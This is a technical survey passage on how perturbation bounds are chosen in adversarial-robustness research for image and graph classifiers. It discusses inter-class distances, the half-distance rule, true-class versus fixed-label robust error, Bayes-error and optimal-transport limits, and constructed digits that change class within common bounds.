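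The factor has to compensate for the use of an average, which gives every image the same bound of 0.072. If an image's nearest neighbour of another class is at 0.05, its ball contains that neighbour. κ also depends on the size of the training sample, which was 2,000 digits and 1,000 photographs for Fawzi and colleagues. Adding images can bring an image's nearest neighbour of another class closer but cannot move it away, so κ tends to fall as a data set grows, even though each image's class-change distance stays the same.

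Fawzi and colleagues did not follow the rule exactly when they judged classifiers either. A linear classifier for the digits changed its answer after an average perturbation of 0.08. They called it highly non-robust because 0.08 is about a tenth of κ, though it is slightly above the bound of 0.072. For the photographs, five classifiers had averages from 0.03 to 0.06, some below the bound of 0.039 and some above it, and the researchers judged all five non-robust. They seem to have asked whether a classifier's average was far smaller than κ, a looser test that does not need an exact divisor.

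### The closest images of different classes

Since a single bound for a whole data set must be smaller than the smallest class-change distance in it, the closest pair of images matters more than the average. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class, after removing duplicates and corrupted data. The smallest distances in five image data sets were:

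| Data set | Images | Smallest max-norm distance | Smallest Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 0.88 | 3.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) | 10,000 | 0.36 | 2.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 0.27 | 3.61 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 98,139 | 0.27 | 5.24 |
| German traffic signs | 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.90 |

Turning one of these MNIST digits into another from a different class requires changing at least one pixel almost completely from black to white or from white to black. Traffic sign images from different classes, by contrast, can be very close together. Dark photographs can produce such small distances, because if no pixel in either picture is brighter than 0.07, no pixel can differ by more than 0.07 between them, whatever signs they show.

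MNIST's classes are much better separated than CIFAR-10's under the max-norm, but MNIST has the closer pair of images from different classes under the Euclidean norm. The Euclidean distance between the two MNIST digits is 3.03, which is smaller than some bounds that researchers have used. Goodfellow's lecture uses 3.96, and Towards Data Science describes 4.5 as a high value from the literature. With either bound, the ball around one of the two digits contains the other, which is a real digit of another class.

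In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) took the same measurement on complete training sets, including those of SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups a subset of ImageNet into nine broad classes.

| Data set | Bound in their experiments | Smallest max-norm distance between classes | Half that distance |
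|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 (94/255) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 (27/255) |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 (12/255) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 (23/255) |

The distances from test images to training images of another class were slightly larger, for example 0.220 on CIFAR-10. For both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the minimum is smaller than the one Risse and colleagues found with 10,000 images. This is expected, because a larger collection is more likely to contain a close pair.

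### The half-distance rule

A bound ε can be too large even if it is only half the distance between two images of different classes. Suppose that a frog *a* and a deer *b* are a distance *D* apart. The image halfway between them is *D*/2 from each. If ε is at least *D*/2, this image is within ε of both, so robust accuracy requires the classifier to label it "frog" as a perturbed version of *a* and "deer" as a perturbed version of *b*, which no classifier can do. The halfway image also has at most one true class, so at least one of the two perturbations that produce it does not preserve the original class.

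If ε is less than *D*/2, the balls do not meet. An image *z* in both would give

$$D\le\|a-z\|+\|z-b\|\le 2\varepsilon<D,$$

which is impossible.

Based on the distances from Risse and colleagues, conflict can begin at 0.135 (about 34/255) on CIFAR-10 and at 0.035 (about 9/255) on the traffic signs. Using the complete CIFAR-10 training set lowers the CIFAR-10 figure to 27/255. The traffic-sign figure is only about 1/255 above the common bound of 8/255 and comes from a subset of 10,000 images, so a larger collection could well contain a conflict at 8/255.

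Risse and colleagues write that on CIFAR-10, every classifier must trade accuracy against robustness once perturbations reach about 0.25, the full distance between two images from different classes. The correct threshold is half that, because a robust classifier must correctly classify the balls around both images, and these meet at half the distance. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) gives the correct figure for a simple case, in which two classes are exactly 2*r* apart and no classifier can be robust beyond *r*.

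Yang and colleagues prove the converse. They call a data distribution *r*-separated if any two examples of different classes are at least 2*r* apart. For such a distribution, a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible example labels every example correctly and keeps that label throughout a ball of radius *r* around it. If an input is less than *r* from a frog, then by the triangle inequality it is more than *r* from every other class, so the classifier labels it "frog".

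To show that real networks can represent such a classifier, Yang and colleagues trained networks with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, the network's robust accuracy at 0.031 (about 8/255) was 99.99%. Without the test images, their best training method reached about 52%. Conflicts between labels therefore cannot explain the low robust accuracy of ordinary training at 8/255.

The proof does not show that a perturbation of 8/255 preserves the true class. Yang and colleagues constructed the nearest-class classifier to label every image within 8/255 of a frog image "frog", whether or not a person would still see a frog. Robust accuracy counts all those labels as correct. The separation between classes shows that the labels required for robustness do not contradict each other, but they could still be wrong.

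Separation also does not ensure that a new image of a frog is close to known images of frogs. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) describes a "misalignment problem", in which a sample is closer to a sample from another class than to samples from its own. Yang and colleagues' classifier avoids this only because it uses every possible example of each class. With a finite training set, a nearest-neighbour classifier may label a new image of a frog as a deer.

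*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) later overstated the measurements. It says that in real-world image data sets, any two data points with different true classes are at least 2*r* apart, with *r* normally 3 to 7 times the usual bound. But those factors come from dividing 2*r* by the bound. Dividing *r* by the bound gives about 3.7 for MNIST, 3.4 for CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for SVHN. With the more common MNIST bound of 0.3, the factor is 1.2.

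The phrase "any two data points" is also broader than the evidence supports. Yang and colleagues measured finite datasets, and they say their results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness for the underlying distribution. They suggest that some images of different classes may be close together but too rare to appear in a test set.

### Why the distance is only an upper limit

A two-line proof relates sampled distances to the class-change distance. Let *x*′ be the nearest example of another class, at distance *D*(*x*) from *x*.

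1. The perturbation *x*′ − *x* has size *D*(*x*) and moves *x* into another true class.
2. Since ε*(*x*) is the size of the smallest perturbation that does this, ε*(*x*) ≤ *D*(*x*).

The distance from *x* to the nearest image of another class in the data set does not set a lower limit on the class-change distance, because the labelling oracle may assign another class to much closer images that are not in the data set. A sampled distance can therefore show that a bound is too large, but not that it is safe. In the toy task, the nearest image of the other class is twice as far away as the class-change distance. The gap is wider on MNIST, where researchers have constructed digits that change class within 0.3, far below the sampled distance of 0.88.

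Even the upper limit depends on correct labels. One picture appears twice in the SVHN training set, once labeled 1 and once labeled 5. If both labels were correct, a perturbation of size zero could change the class. Yang and colleagues removed both copies and one highly noisy example, three of 73,257 training examples, before calculating their minimum distance of 0.094. In Restricted ImageNet, they found three duplicated pictures with conflicting labels, such as "cat" and "dog", and two very noisy ones. Removing such examples is reasonable, but it matters a great deal because the smallest distance depends on a single pair of images.

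Yang and colleagues repeated their measurements with randomly assigned labels. In a ten-class data set, any given image then has a different label from about nine out of ten of the others, so the nearest image with a different label is usually the nearest image overall. The table gives max-norm distances between training images.

| Data set | Smallest, real labels | Smallest, random labels | Average, real labels | Average, random labels |
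|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.231 | 0.990 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.125 | 0.479 | 0.476 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.012 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.000 | 0.492 | 0.485 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that different classes are much better separated than images within a class. The smallest distances support this, since the closest pairs usually belong to the same class. But for photographs, the average distance to the nearest image hardly changes when images of the same class are excluded. On CIFAR-10, the nearest image of another class is typically about as far away as the nearest image of any class. For a typical photograph, this distance mostly reflects how thinly 50,000 images are spread through a space of 3,072 dimensions, so it is little help in estimating how much the image can change before its true class does.

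### Inter-class distance and robust accuracy

If classes are farther apart, a robust classifier ought to be easier to train. Ding and colleagues tested this by altering images while keeping their content recognisable. For each altered data set, they trained new classifiers and tested them on images altered in the same way. One alteration, called saturation, pushes every pixel value *x* towards 0 or 1:

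$$\hat{x}=\frac{\operatorname{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2}+\frac12 .$$

At *p* = 2 the image stays the same, and as *p* grows, every pixel value approaches 0 or 1. On CIFAR-10, raising *p* from 2 to 16 lowered the accuracy of an ordinarily trained model only from 95.0% to 92.9%, but raised an adversarially trained model's robust accuracy against perturbations of size 8/255 from 43.2% to 79.4%. On MNIST, Ding and colleagues blurred the edges of the digits. The strongest blur lowered robust accuracy against perturbations of size 0.3 from 95.1% to 83.1%, while ordinary accuracy stayed at about 99%.

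Inter-class distance was measured by averaging the Euclidean distance from each image to the nearest 10% of images from other classes, then averaging the lowest 10% of these values within each class. This makes the result less dependent on a single unusual pair of images than a minimum would be. The distance rose steadily with saturation and, across the altered data sets, correlated strongly and positively with robust accuracy.

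They then looked for data sets with equal distances but different robust accuracies. They reduced the contrast of the original digits, and of a pure black-and-white version, until their inter-class distances matched those of the blurred digits.

| Inter-class distance | Blurred digits | Original digits, lower contrast | Black-and-white digits, lower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.12 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
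| 7.01 | 90.3% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
| 6.85 | 89.6% | 94.9% | 98.5% |

At a distance of 6.85, robust accuracy differs by almost nine percentage points. Inter-class distance is therefore a useful but incomplete predictor of how well adversarial training works. It may be even less useful for choosing a perturbation bound, because these robust accuracies are based on the assumption that a perturbation of 0.3 or 8/255 never changes the true class.

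Ding and colleagues reduced contrast by replacing each pixel value *x* with α(*x* − 0.5) + 0.5, where α is less than 1. This multiplies every difference between two images by α. If people give the low-contrast image the same class as the original, a perturbation δ that changes the original's class becomes αδ, and the distance to a class change shrinks by the same factor. At half contrast, for example, blank pixels have the value 0.25 and inked pixels 0.75. A perturbation of 0.3 can push either kind past 0.5, so the threshold argument for the MNIST bound no longer works, although the digits are the same.

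When Ding and colleagues made the CIFAR-10 photographs lighter or darker, ordinary accuracy remained almost constant but robust accuracy varied widely. A bound that suits one collection of photographs may therefore not suit another collection showing the same objects in different light.

### Robustness curves

On CIFAR-10, every bound up to 26/255 passes the half-distance test, and which classifier looks best can depend on the bound chosen within that range. Risse and colleagues compared networks trained with four methods designed to improve robustness. The table shows the networks' robust error, estimated with strong attacks.

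| Training method | Error at 1/255 | Error at 4/255 | Error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Training on a provable limit on the loss | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Wide margins in several norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four methods at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. Both bounds are common in published work, so a researcher could use either without explaining the choice, and the conclusion would depend on which one they used. Risse and colleagues examined 22 papers on robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single bound, five for a few bounds, and five for a wide range.

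Risse and colleagues recommend reporting a robustness curve, which plots robust error against every value of the perturbation bound ε. The curve never falls as ε grows, because a larger ball around an image contains every image in a smaller one. Where two curves cross, the ranking of the classifiers changes. Testing a few extra bounds does not always reveal this. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of bounds with none in common, there are a data distribution and two classifiers such that one is better at every bound on the first list and the other is better at every bound on the second.

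A curve can also suggest that a training method overfits to its test. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the curves for one method changed slope near 0.1, the bound used in training. Training may have moved the classifier's decision boundaries just beyond the tested distance, which lowers the reported error without making the classifier behave more like a person.

Full curves take a lot of computation because an attack has to search for the smallest successful perturbation of each image. Risse and colleagues acknowledge that the curves still require a decision about which perturbations are small, so they also measured inter-class distances. On CIFAR-10, overlapping balls make some robust error unavoidable at bounds of 27/255 and above. At smaller bounds, the curve may still count a classifier as wrong for correctly changing its answer, and the distances between sampled images don't show how often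 that happens.

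## Theory: class change when the data distribution is known

When researchers choose the data distribution themselves, they can calculate how often a perturbation within the bound changes the true class. Bayes' rule uses the frequency of each class and the density of its inputs to give the probability of every class at any point, including points that no sample contains. The true class is the most probable one. The Bayes classifier returns that class, and no classifier makes fewer errors on unaltered inputs. Its remaining error, the Bayes error, exists because classes overlap, meaning that the same input can have different labels.

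### Fixed-label and true-class error

The usual formula for robust error compares the classifier's answer on a perturbed input with the label of the original input. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) found that published definitions use three different comparisons. In the table, *f* is the classifier, *c* gives the true class, and *x*′ is the perturbed version of *x*.

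| Definition | An attack succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*) |
| Fixed label ("corrupted instance" in the paper) | *f*(*x*′) ≠ *c*(*x*) |
| True class ("error region" in the paper) | *f*(*x*′) ≠ *c*(*x*′) |

All three agree if the classifier labels the original inputs correctly and no perturbation within the bound changes the true class. If some perturbations do change the true class, even a perfect classifier can have a large fixed-label error. Its true-class error is still zero at every bound, because *f* and *c* are the same function.

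The fixed-label definition can also make a poor classifier look robust. Suppose that inputs are long strings of random bits, and that the true class is "positive" when ten particular bits are all 1. A classifier has learned a rule that requires those ten bits and 90 others to be 1. An attacker has to switch on about 50 bits to make it answer "positive" on a typical negative input, so it seems very robust. But switching on the relevant bits that are 0, about five of the ten, makes the input truly positive, and the classifier still answers "negative". Only the true-class definition counts this case, called an invariance example, as an error. Diochnos and colleagues' formulas for rules of this kind show the same gap between the two definitions.

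Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, use a narrower true-class definition. It counts a perturbation only if the true class stays the same and the classifier was right to begin with:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\substack{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\\ c(x+\delta)=c(x)}}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)\ne c(x)\}-\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\ne c(x)\}\Big]$$

The condition *c*(*x* + δ) = *c*(*x*) excludes every perturbation that changes the class, so this version leaves out invariance examples, which the version by Diochnos and colleagues includes.

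Suggala and colleagues prove that if *c* is the Bayes classifier, then minimising ordinary error plus any multiple of this risk yields a Bayes classifier, so robustness in this sense does not reduce accuracy. For the fixed-label version, they can prove this only under a margin condition, which requires zero probability of drawing an input that lies within ε of a point with a different most probable class. If no Bayes classifier meets the condition, giving robustness enough weight in training produces a classifier that makes more ordinary errors than a Bayes classifier.

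A test of this used points from two squares, each with sides of length 2, separated by a gap of 2. In one square, 70% of the labels were positive, and in the other, 30% were, so the Bayes error was 30%. Linear classifiers trained with fixed labels kept an ordinary error of 30% up to a max-norm bound of 1, half the width of the gap. At larger bounds, their error could rise above 30%.

### Two Gaussian classes

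In most models the classes have no gap between them. Suppose that each input is a single number and that two equally common classes have normal distributions with a variance of 1, one centred at 2 and the other at −2. The most probable class changes at 0, so the Bayes classifier uses only the sign of the input. It is wrong when an input falls on the wrong side of 0, more than two standard deviations from the centre of its own class. This happens with a probability of 2.3%.

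If an attacker can move each input by up to 1 and the labels stay fixed, the classifier also fails on every positive input between 0 and 1 and every negative input between −1 and 0. Its error is then 15.9%, the probability of a deviation of more than one standard deviation in one direction.

| ε | Fixed-label error of the Bayes classifier | Inputs whose most probable class can change |
|---|---|---|
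| 0 | 2.3% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| 1.5 | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

At ε = 1, 15.7% of inputs are close enough to the boundary for a perturbation to change their most probable class. Inputs whose labels match their side of the boundary make up 13.6 percentage points of this, and account for the entire increase in error from 2.3% to 15.9%. The other 2.1 points were already errors. The correct answer changes for all 15.7% of inputs, as does the classifier's, and both true-class definitions give the classifier an error of zero.

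Consider a worse classifier that puts the boundary at 0.5. It misclassifies everything between 0 and 0.5.

| | Boundary at 0 | Boundary at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Fixed-label error at ε = 1 | 15.9% | 18.8% |
| True-class error, Diochnos and colleagues' definition | 0% | 23.3% |
| True-class error, Suggala and colleagues' definition | 0% | 12.4% |

The two classifiers' fixed-label errors differ by only 2.9 points, because most of the error comes from class changes that affect both. The true-class errors measure only the error caused by the misplaced boundary. Diochnos and colleagues' figure is higher than Suggala and colleagues' because it includes inputs that start in the strip between 0 and 0.5 and negative inputs that an attacker pushes into it, which changes their true class but not the classifier's answer.

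When the perturbation bound is large, the Bayes classifier can even do worse than a program that gives the same answer to every input. At ε = 3, the Bayes classifier has a fixed-label error of 84.1%, compared with 50% for the program. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, likewise warns against confusing the smallest achievable error under attack with the Bayes classifier's error under attack.

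With more than one coordinate, a fixed-label test can also penalise a classifier for using real evidence. Suppose the class centres are (2, 0.5) and (−2, −0.5), with a variance of 1 in each coordinate. The Bayes classifier uses both coordinates and errs on 2.0% of unaltered inputs. A max-norm bound of 0.5 lets the attacker cancel the whole difference in the second coordinate, so the best classifier under this attack ignores it and errs on 2.3% of unaltered inputs. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) show that, in general, a max-norm attack on classes like these makes any feature smaller than the bound useless, even though it would help to classify unaltered inputs.

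### Failures without a class change

Some adversarial examples do not change the true class, even in these simple models. Suggala and colleagues consider Gaussian classes that differ in only a few coordinates and a linear classifier that also gives a small weight to each of the others. For example, suppose the class centres are 3 from the boundary and the classifier gives each of 10,000 irrelevant coordinates a weight of 0.01. Its error on unperturbed inputs is 0.22%, compared with 0.13% for the Bayes classifier. Shifting every irrelevant coordinate by 0.18 in the harmful direction makes the linear classifier wrong on 99.8% of inputs. The most probable class stays the same because it does not depend on those coordinates.

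Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, find a similar weakness in a model that predicts a number instead of a class. One coordinate fully determines the correct answer, so an attacker who changes only the other coordinates cannot change that answer. Predictors can be accurate on random test inputs but still sensitive to this attack, and reducing that sensitivity takes more training data.

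Diochnos and colleagues prove a limit for every classification task on uniformly random bit strings. If a classifier errs on 1% of strings of length *n*, an attacker needs to change at most about 1.17√*n* bits on average to reach a string whose true class the classifier gets wrong. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is about 117 bits. Unlike the errors in the Gaussian example, these errors still count under the true-class definition, although some of them may be invariance examples.

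### Limits from optimal transport

Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the smallest fixed-label error that any classifier could achieve. Each frog in a data set is paired with a different deer. If the balls around the two images in a pair overlap, any classifier will get at least one of them wrong under attack. With four frogs and four deer, if the pairing with the most overlaps has exactly one, the smallest possible error is one in eight, and some classifier always achieves this minimum.

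Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost, extends the argument to continuous distributions. A pair costs 0 if the balls overlap and 1 if they do not. If *C* is the lowest average cost over all pairings, the smallest possible fixed-label error is

$$R^*_\varepsilon=\frac{1-C}{2}.$$

In the example with four frogs and four deer, *C* is 3/4 and the formula gives 1/8. For the one-dimensional Gaussian classes at ε = 1, the formula gives 15.9%, so no classifier can do better than the Bayes classifier in that case.

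This minimum also puts a lower limit on how often the true class can change. The Bayes classifier's fixed-label error has two parts: its ordinary error, and the inputs that it labels correctly but whose most probable class can change within ε. The total cannot be less than *R*\*<sub>ε</sub>. Therefore, with *R*\*<sub>0</sub> for the Bayes error,

$$\Pr(\text{the most probable class can change within }\varepsilon)\;\ge\;R^*_\varepsilon-R^*_0 .$$

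In the Gaussian example, the right side is 13.6% and the actual share is 15.7%. Whenever the right side is positive, the bound is not label-preserving. If it is zero, the bound may still not be label-preserving, because a frog's class can change even when no deer is near enough to cause a conflict.

To calculate the limit for images, Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes per dataset. They used 3s and 7s from MNIST, and the classes numbered 3 and 7 from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 (cats and horses in CIFAR-10). Under the max-norm, the smallest possible error for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST was almost always zero until the bound reached 0.5, where every image can become the same grey rectangle and the minimum jumps to 50%. For CIFAR-10 it rose above zero only after 0.2 (51/255), so it was zero at the usual bound of 8/255.

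Under the Euclidean norm, adversarially trained networks had larger errors than the calculated minimum, and the gap widened as the perturbation bound grew. Training stopped converging at bounds above 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that many perturbed images were close to the boundary at those bounds.

These image results come from treating 4,000 pictures as the whole distribution. This makes the calculated minimum too low on average, because a classifier faces fewer conflicts on those pictures than on all possible pictures of cats and horses. The formula also assumes two equally common classes, but *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) extends the approach to classes of unequal frequency. Dohmatob extends the lower limit to attacks that no norm describes, such as erasing pixels. He finds that the limit is exact for distance-based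 attacks if every pair of inputs has a point halfway between them, which is true under the max-norm and the Euclidean norm.

### Limits from Bayes error

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, report much stricter limits. They spread the probability of each input evenly over the ball of allowed perturbations around it and keep the original label. This blurs the classes into each other, so the Bayes error can only grow or stay the same. With a max-norm bound of 0.15, it rose from 8.54% to 9.24% on Moons and from 5.39% to 9.66% on Chan, two artificial data sets with two-dimensional inputs.

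From the blurred classes, Zhang and Sun calculate a ceiling on certified robust accuracy, the share of inputs for which a classifier provably gives the right answer throughout the ball. For CIFAR-10 at a max-norm bound of 2/255, the ceiling is 67.49%, and certified training had reached 62.84% by 2023. For Fashion-MNIST at 0.1, the ceiling is about 75%, and their own network reached 73.78%.

Other results make it hard to believe that 67.49% is a real limit, which would mean that at least 30% of CIFAR-10 images are impossible to classify robustly at a quarter of the usual bound. The best classifier on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at the usual bound of 8/255, where the limit should be even lower. Attacks can miss failures, so the classifier's true robust accuracy may be lower, but Yang and colleagues also found the CIFAR-10 classes too far apart for their perturbed images to overlap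 at that bound.

One likely reason is that Zhang and Sun estimate the distribution with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth hump of probability around every known image and adds the humps together. The images are so sparse that the overlap between classes depends heavily on how wide the humps are. Zhang and Sun estimate the original Bayes errors of Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 at only 3.1% to 5.2%, so most of the unavoidable error comes from the blurring.

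Another problem is that the formula for the ceiling averages over inputs from the blurred classes, whereas a test of robust accuracy starts from unaltered inputs. For the one-dimensional Gaussian classes at ε = 1, the formula gives a ceiling of 80.5%, but the Bayes classifier's robust accuracy is 84.1%. The published ceilings are therefore better read as estimates for a smoothed model of the data than as limits that no classifier can exceed.

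Zhang and Sun respond to evidence that real classes are well separated. They point out that photographs lose information, so a picture that looks like a cat may show the back of a dog. They also note that human annotators disagreed about the labels of more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they re-examined. This disagreement supports a Bayes error above zero, but because the images were unaltered, it does not show how many more would become ambiguous after a change of 2/255.

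Zhang and Sun also tried a stricter test, in which the classifier has to match the labels of neighbouring inputs as well. On Moons, certified accuracy fell from 84.24% to less than 10<sup>−7</sup>. The classes in Moons overlap, so a large enough sample puts both labels in almost every ball, and no classifier can match both. Using the most probable class as the true class avoids this problem, because each point then has only one correct answer.

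Probabilistic robustness is a weaker requirement that lets a classifier fail on a small share of the perturbations in each ball. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) shows that Bayes error also limits probabilistic robustness, but this limit corresponds to the limit on full robustness in a much smaller ball.

### Counting class changes in graphs

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them, such as people and their friendships. A graph neural network classifies a node from its own features and its connections, and an attacker tries to change the predicted class by adding or removing a few edges. People can't easily tell by looking at a large graph whether a node still belongs to its class. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) therefore generated graphs from a known distribution and used the Bayes classifier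 to determine each node's true class.

Each graph had 1,000 nodes in two equally likely classes. Two nodes were connected with a probability of 0.63% if they were in the same class and 0.15% if they were not. These probabilities are modelled on Cora, a standard real graph, and give a node about four edges on average. Each node also had 21 features with a Gaussian distribution. The researchers varied the distance between the feature centres of the two classes, then added a new node and connected it to nodes of the other class until the attacker's budget ran out.

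An edge is 4.2 times as likely within a class as between classes, so each new edge to the other class divides the odds in favour of the original class by about 4.2. The table shows how often adding such edges changed the most probable class.

| Distance between feature centres, in standard deviations | Best accuracy without edges | 1 edge | 3 edges | As many edges as the node has | Two more than that |
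|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 11.2% | 53.8% | 60.0% | 100% |
| 1 | 68.4% | 9.1% | 46.8% | 55.4% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 4.4% | 28.8% | 39.6% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 21.9% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 9.1% |

Adding three edges, a budget researchers commonly allow, changes the true class of almost half the nodes when the classes' features are one standard deviation apart. When the features alone identify the class almost perfectly, the same budget changes the true class of very few nodes. A budget can therefore be safe in one graph and far too large in another with the same number of edges.

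Gosch and colleagues then measured how much of a network's apparent robustness came from keeping its answer after the true class had changed, which they call over-robustness. They allowed as many edge changes as the node had edges. When the feature centres were 0.5 apart, over-robustness made up 30.3% of the measured robustness of a graph convolutional network, a common design. Against Nettack, an attack designed to fool such networks, the share was 11.4%. A classifier that ignores edges is perfectly robust to edge changes under the fixed-label definition, however badly it classifies the nodes.

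Combining the network with label propagation, which spreads the known labels along the edges, reduced the figure from 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering test accuracy. The choice of definition affected the networks' measured robustness more than their ranking. The fixed-label and true-class definitions ranked the networks consistently under strong attacks, but the rankings could differ significantly under weak ones.

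Gosch and colleagues could not measure over-robustness directly on real graphs, because the data distribution is unknown. On Cora-ML, a version of Cora, a typical node with a single edge kept its predicted class after more than ten edge changes. They suspect that the most resistant predictions are over-robust, because that many new edges would probably change the most probable class in a synthetic graph. But the true class on Cora-ML may depend more on node features than it does in their synthetic graphs.

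### Letting the bound depend on the input

A single bound on perturbation size is too large for inputs near a class boundary and unnecessarily small for those far from it. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, perturbations of size up to 1 can change the most probable class of 15.7% of inputs, yet half of all inputs are more than 2 from the boundary, so a bound of 2 would be safe for them.

If each input's bound is instead a fixed fraction of its distance to the boundary, such as 90%, no allowed perturbation can cross the boundary. The Bayes classifier's fixed-label error then stays at 2.3%, and the test still includes large perturbations of inputs far from the boundary. A classifier with its boundary at 0.5 would fail on many inputs just above 0.5, because their allowed perturbations reach into the strip it misclassifies.

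*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) develops a general theory in which each input has its own robustness region. Its target is the neighborhood preserving Bayes optimal classifier, which has the highest possible accuracy and, among classifiers with that accuracy, is locally as robust as possible. The robustness regions therefore have to fit around the most accurate classifier, whereas the usual training with one fixed bound may give up accuracy to meet that bound.

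They call a learning method "neighborhood consistent" if, for any data distribution, the share of inputs that it labels correctly throughout their regions approaches the Bayes classifier's accuracy as the training set grows. A parameter κ sets the size of these regions, which approach the full regions as κ approaches 1.

These regions are hard to determine because they depend on the true class boundary, which the classifier is supposed to learn. A finite data set can only estimate that boundary. The distance to the nearest example of another class can be much larger than the class-change distance, so it cannot be used instead. An input-dependent bound based on a poor estimate can therefore be too large for the inputs it should protect.

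### Why photographs are harder

A Gaussian distribution gives every point some probability, so every perturbed input has a most probable class. But a photograph of a frog with carefully chosen noise added is probably not a picture that any camera would take. If its probability is zero, the distribution of photographs does not give it a class. Many different classifiers can then be Bayes classifiers, because they differ only on images that never occur.

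Suggala and colleagues study a simple version of this problem, with Gaussian data that vary in only a few of many coordinates. The other coordinates are always zero, so a classifier's weights on them do not affect its ordinary accuracy. Gradient descent from a random start reaches the lowest possible ordinary error, but the resulting classifier keeps random weights on the unused coordinates. Small changes to those coordinates then make it disagree with a chosen reference classifier that ignores them on at least 95% of inputs. The data alone do not determine which classifier is right about the altered inputs. For photographs, human judgement serves as the reference.

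Some calculations remain impractical even when the distribution is fully known. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) prove that finding the classifier with the lowest fixed-label error is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known for all cases. They therefore turn to simple Gaussian distributions and images of random black and white pixels, and calculate how large the bound can get before even the best classifier can do no better than guess. That limit is far too large to use as ε. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example it is 2, but almost one input in six can already change its true class at a bound of 1.

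## Constructed images that change class within the usual bounds

Researchers who don't know the data distribution can still test a bound by constructing an image inside the ball and asking people what it shows. If people name a new class, the bound is too large for the original image. If a classifier still assigns the original class to the constructed image, that image is an invariance example.

The idea first appeared without any bound. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an invertible network, whose input can be recomputed exactly from its output. The network had as many output values as the image had pixel values but used only 1,000 of them to choose among the ImageNet classes. The researchers combined those 1,000 values from one image with the remaining values from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting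 image looked like the second but had exactly the class probabilities of the first. The network's error rate on ordinary images was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of VGG-19, a standard design.

These changes are about as large as the difference between two photographs, so we can learn nothing about ε from them. Tramèr and colleagues add that the attack is trivial without a bound. If a classifier mistakes some ordinary 3 for an 8, anyone can "perturb" an 8 into that 3.

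*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) introduced the bound. One of its examples is a digit classifier that applies the 0.5 threshold from the argument for the MNIST bound. The threshold removes almost any perturbation below 0.5, but it also erases faint strokes that people can read, so a 1 and an image that people read as a 4 can become identical. The same five researchers published the full study in 2020, with Tramèr as first author.

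### Constructing the digits

To change a digit *x* under the max-norm, the algorithm of Tramèr and colleagues works as follows:

1. Choose a target class that resembles the digit. A 1, for example, gets a 7 or a 4.
2. Take the training images of that class and rotate them by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, shear them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%. These changes should not alter what a digit is.
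3. Keep the transformed image *t* that is closest to *x*.
4. Move every pixel of *x* towards *t* by as much as the bound allows:

$$x'_i = x_i + \max\big(-\varepsilon,\ \min(\varepsilon,\ t_i - x_i)\big).$$

At ε = 0.3, a stroke found only in the target rises from 0 to 0.3, and a stroke found only in the original fades from 1 to 0.7. The original's stroke is still clearly darker. At ε = 0.4, the values are 0.4 and 0.6, so it is much harder to see which stroke is darker.

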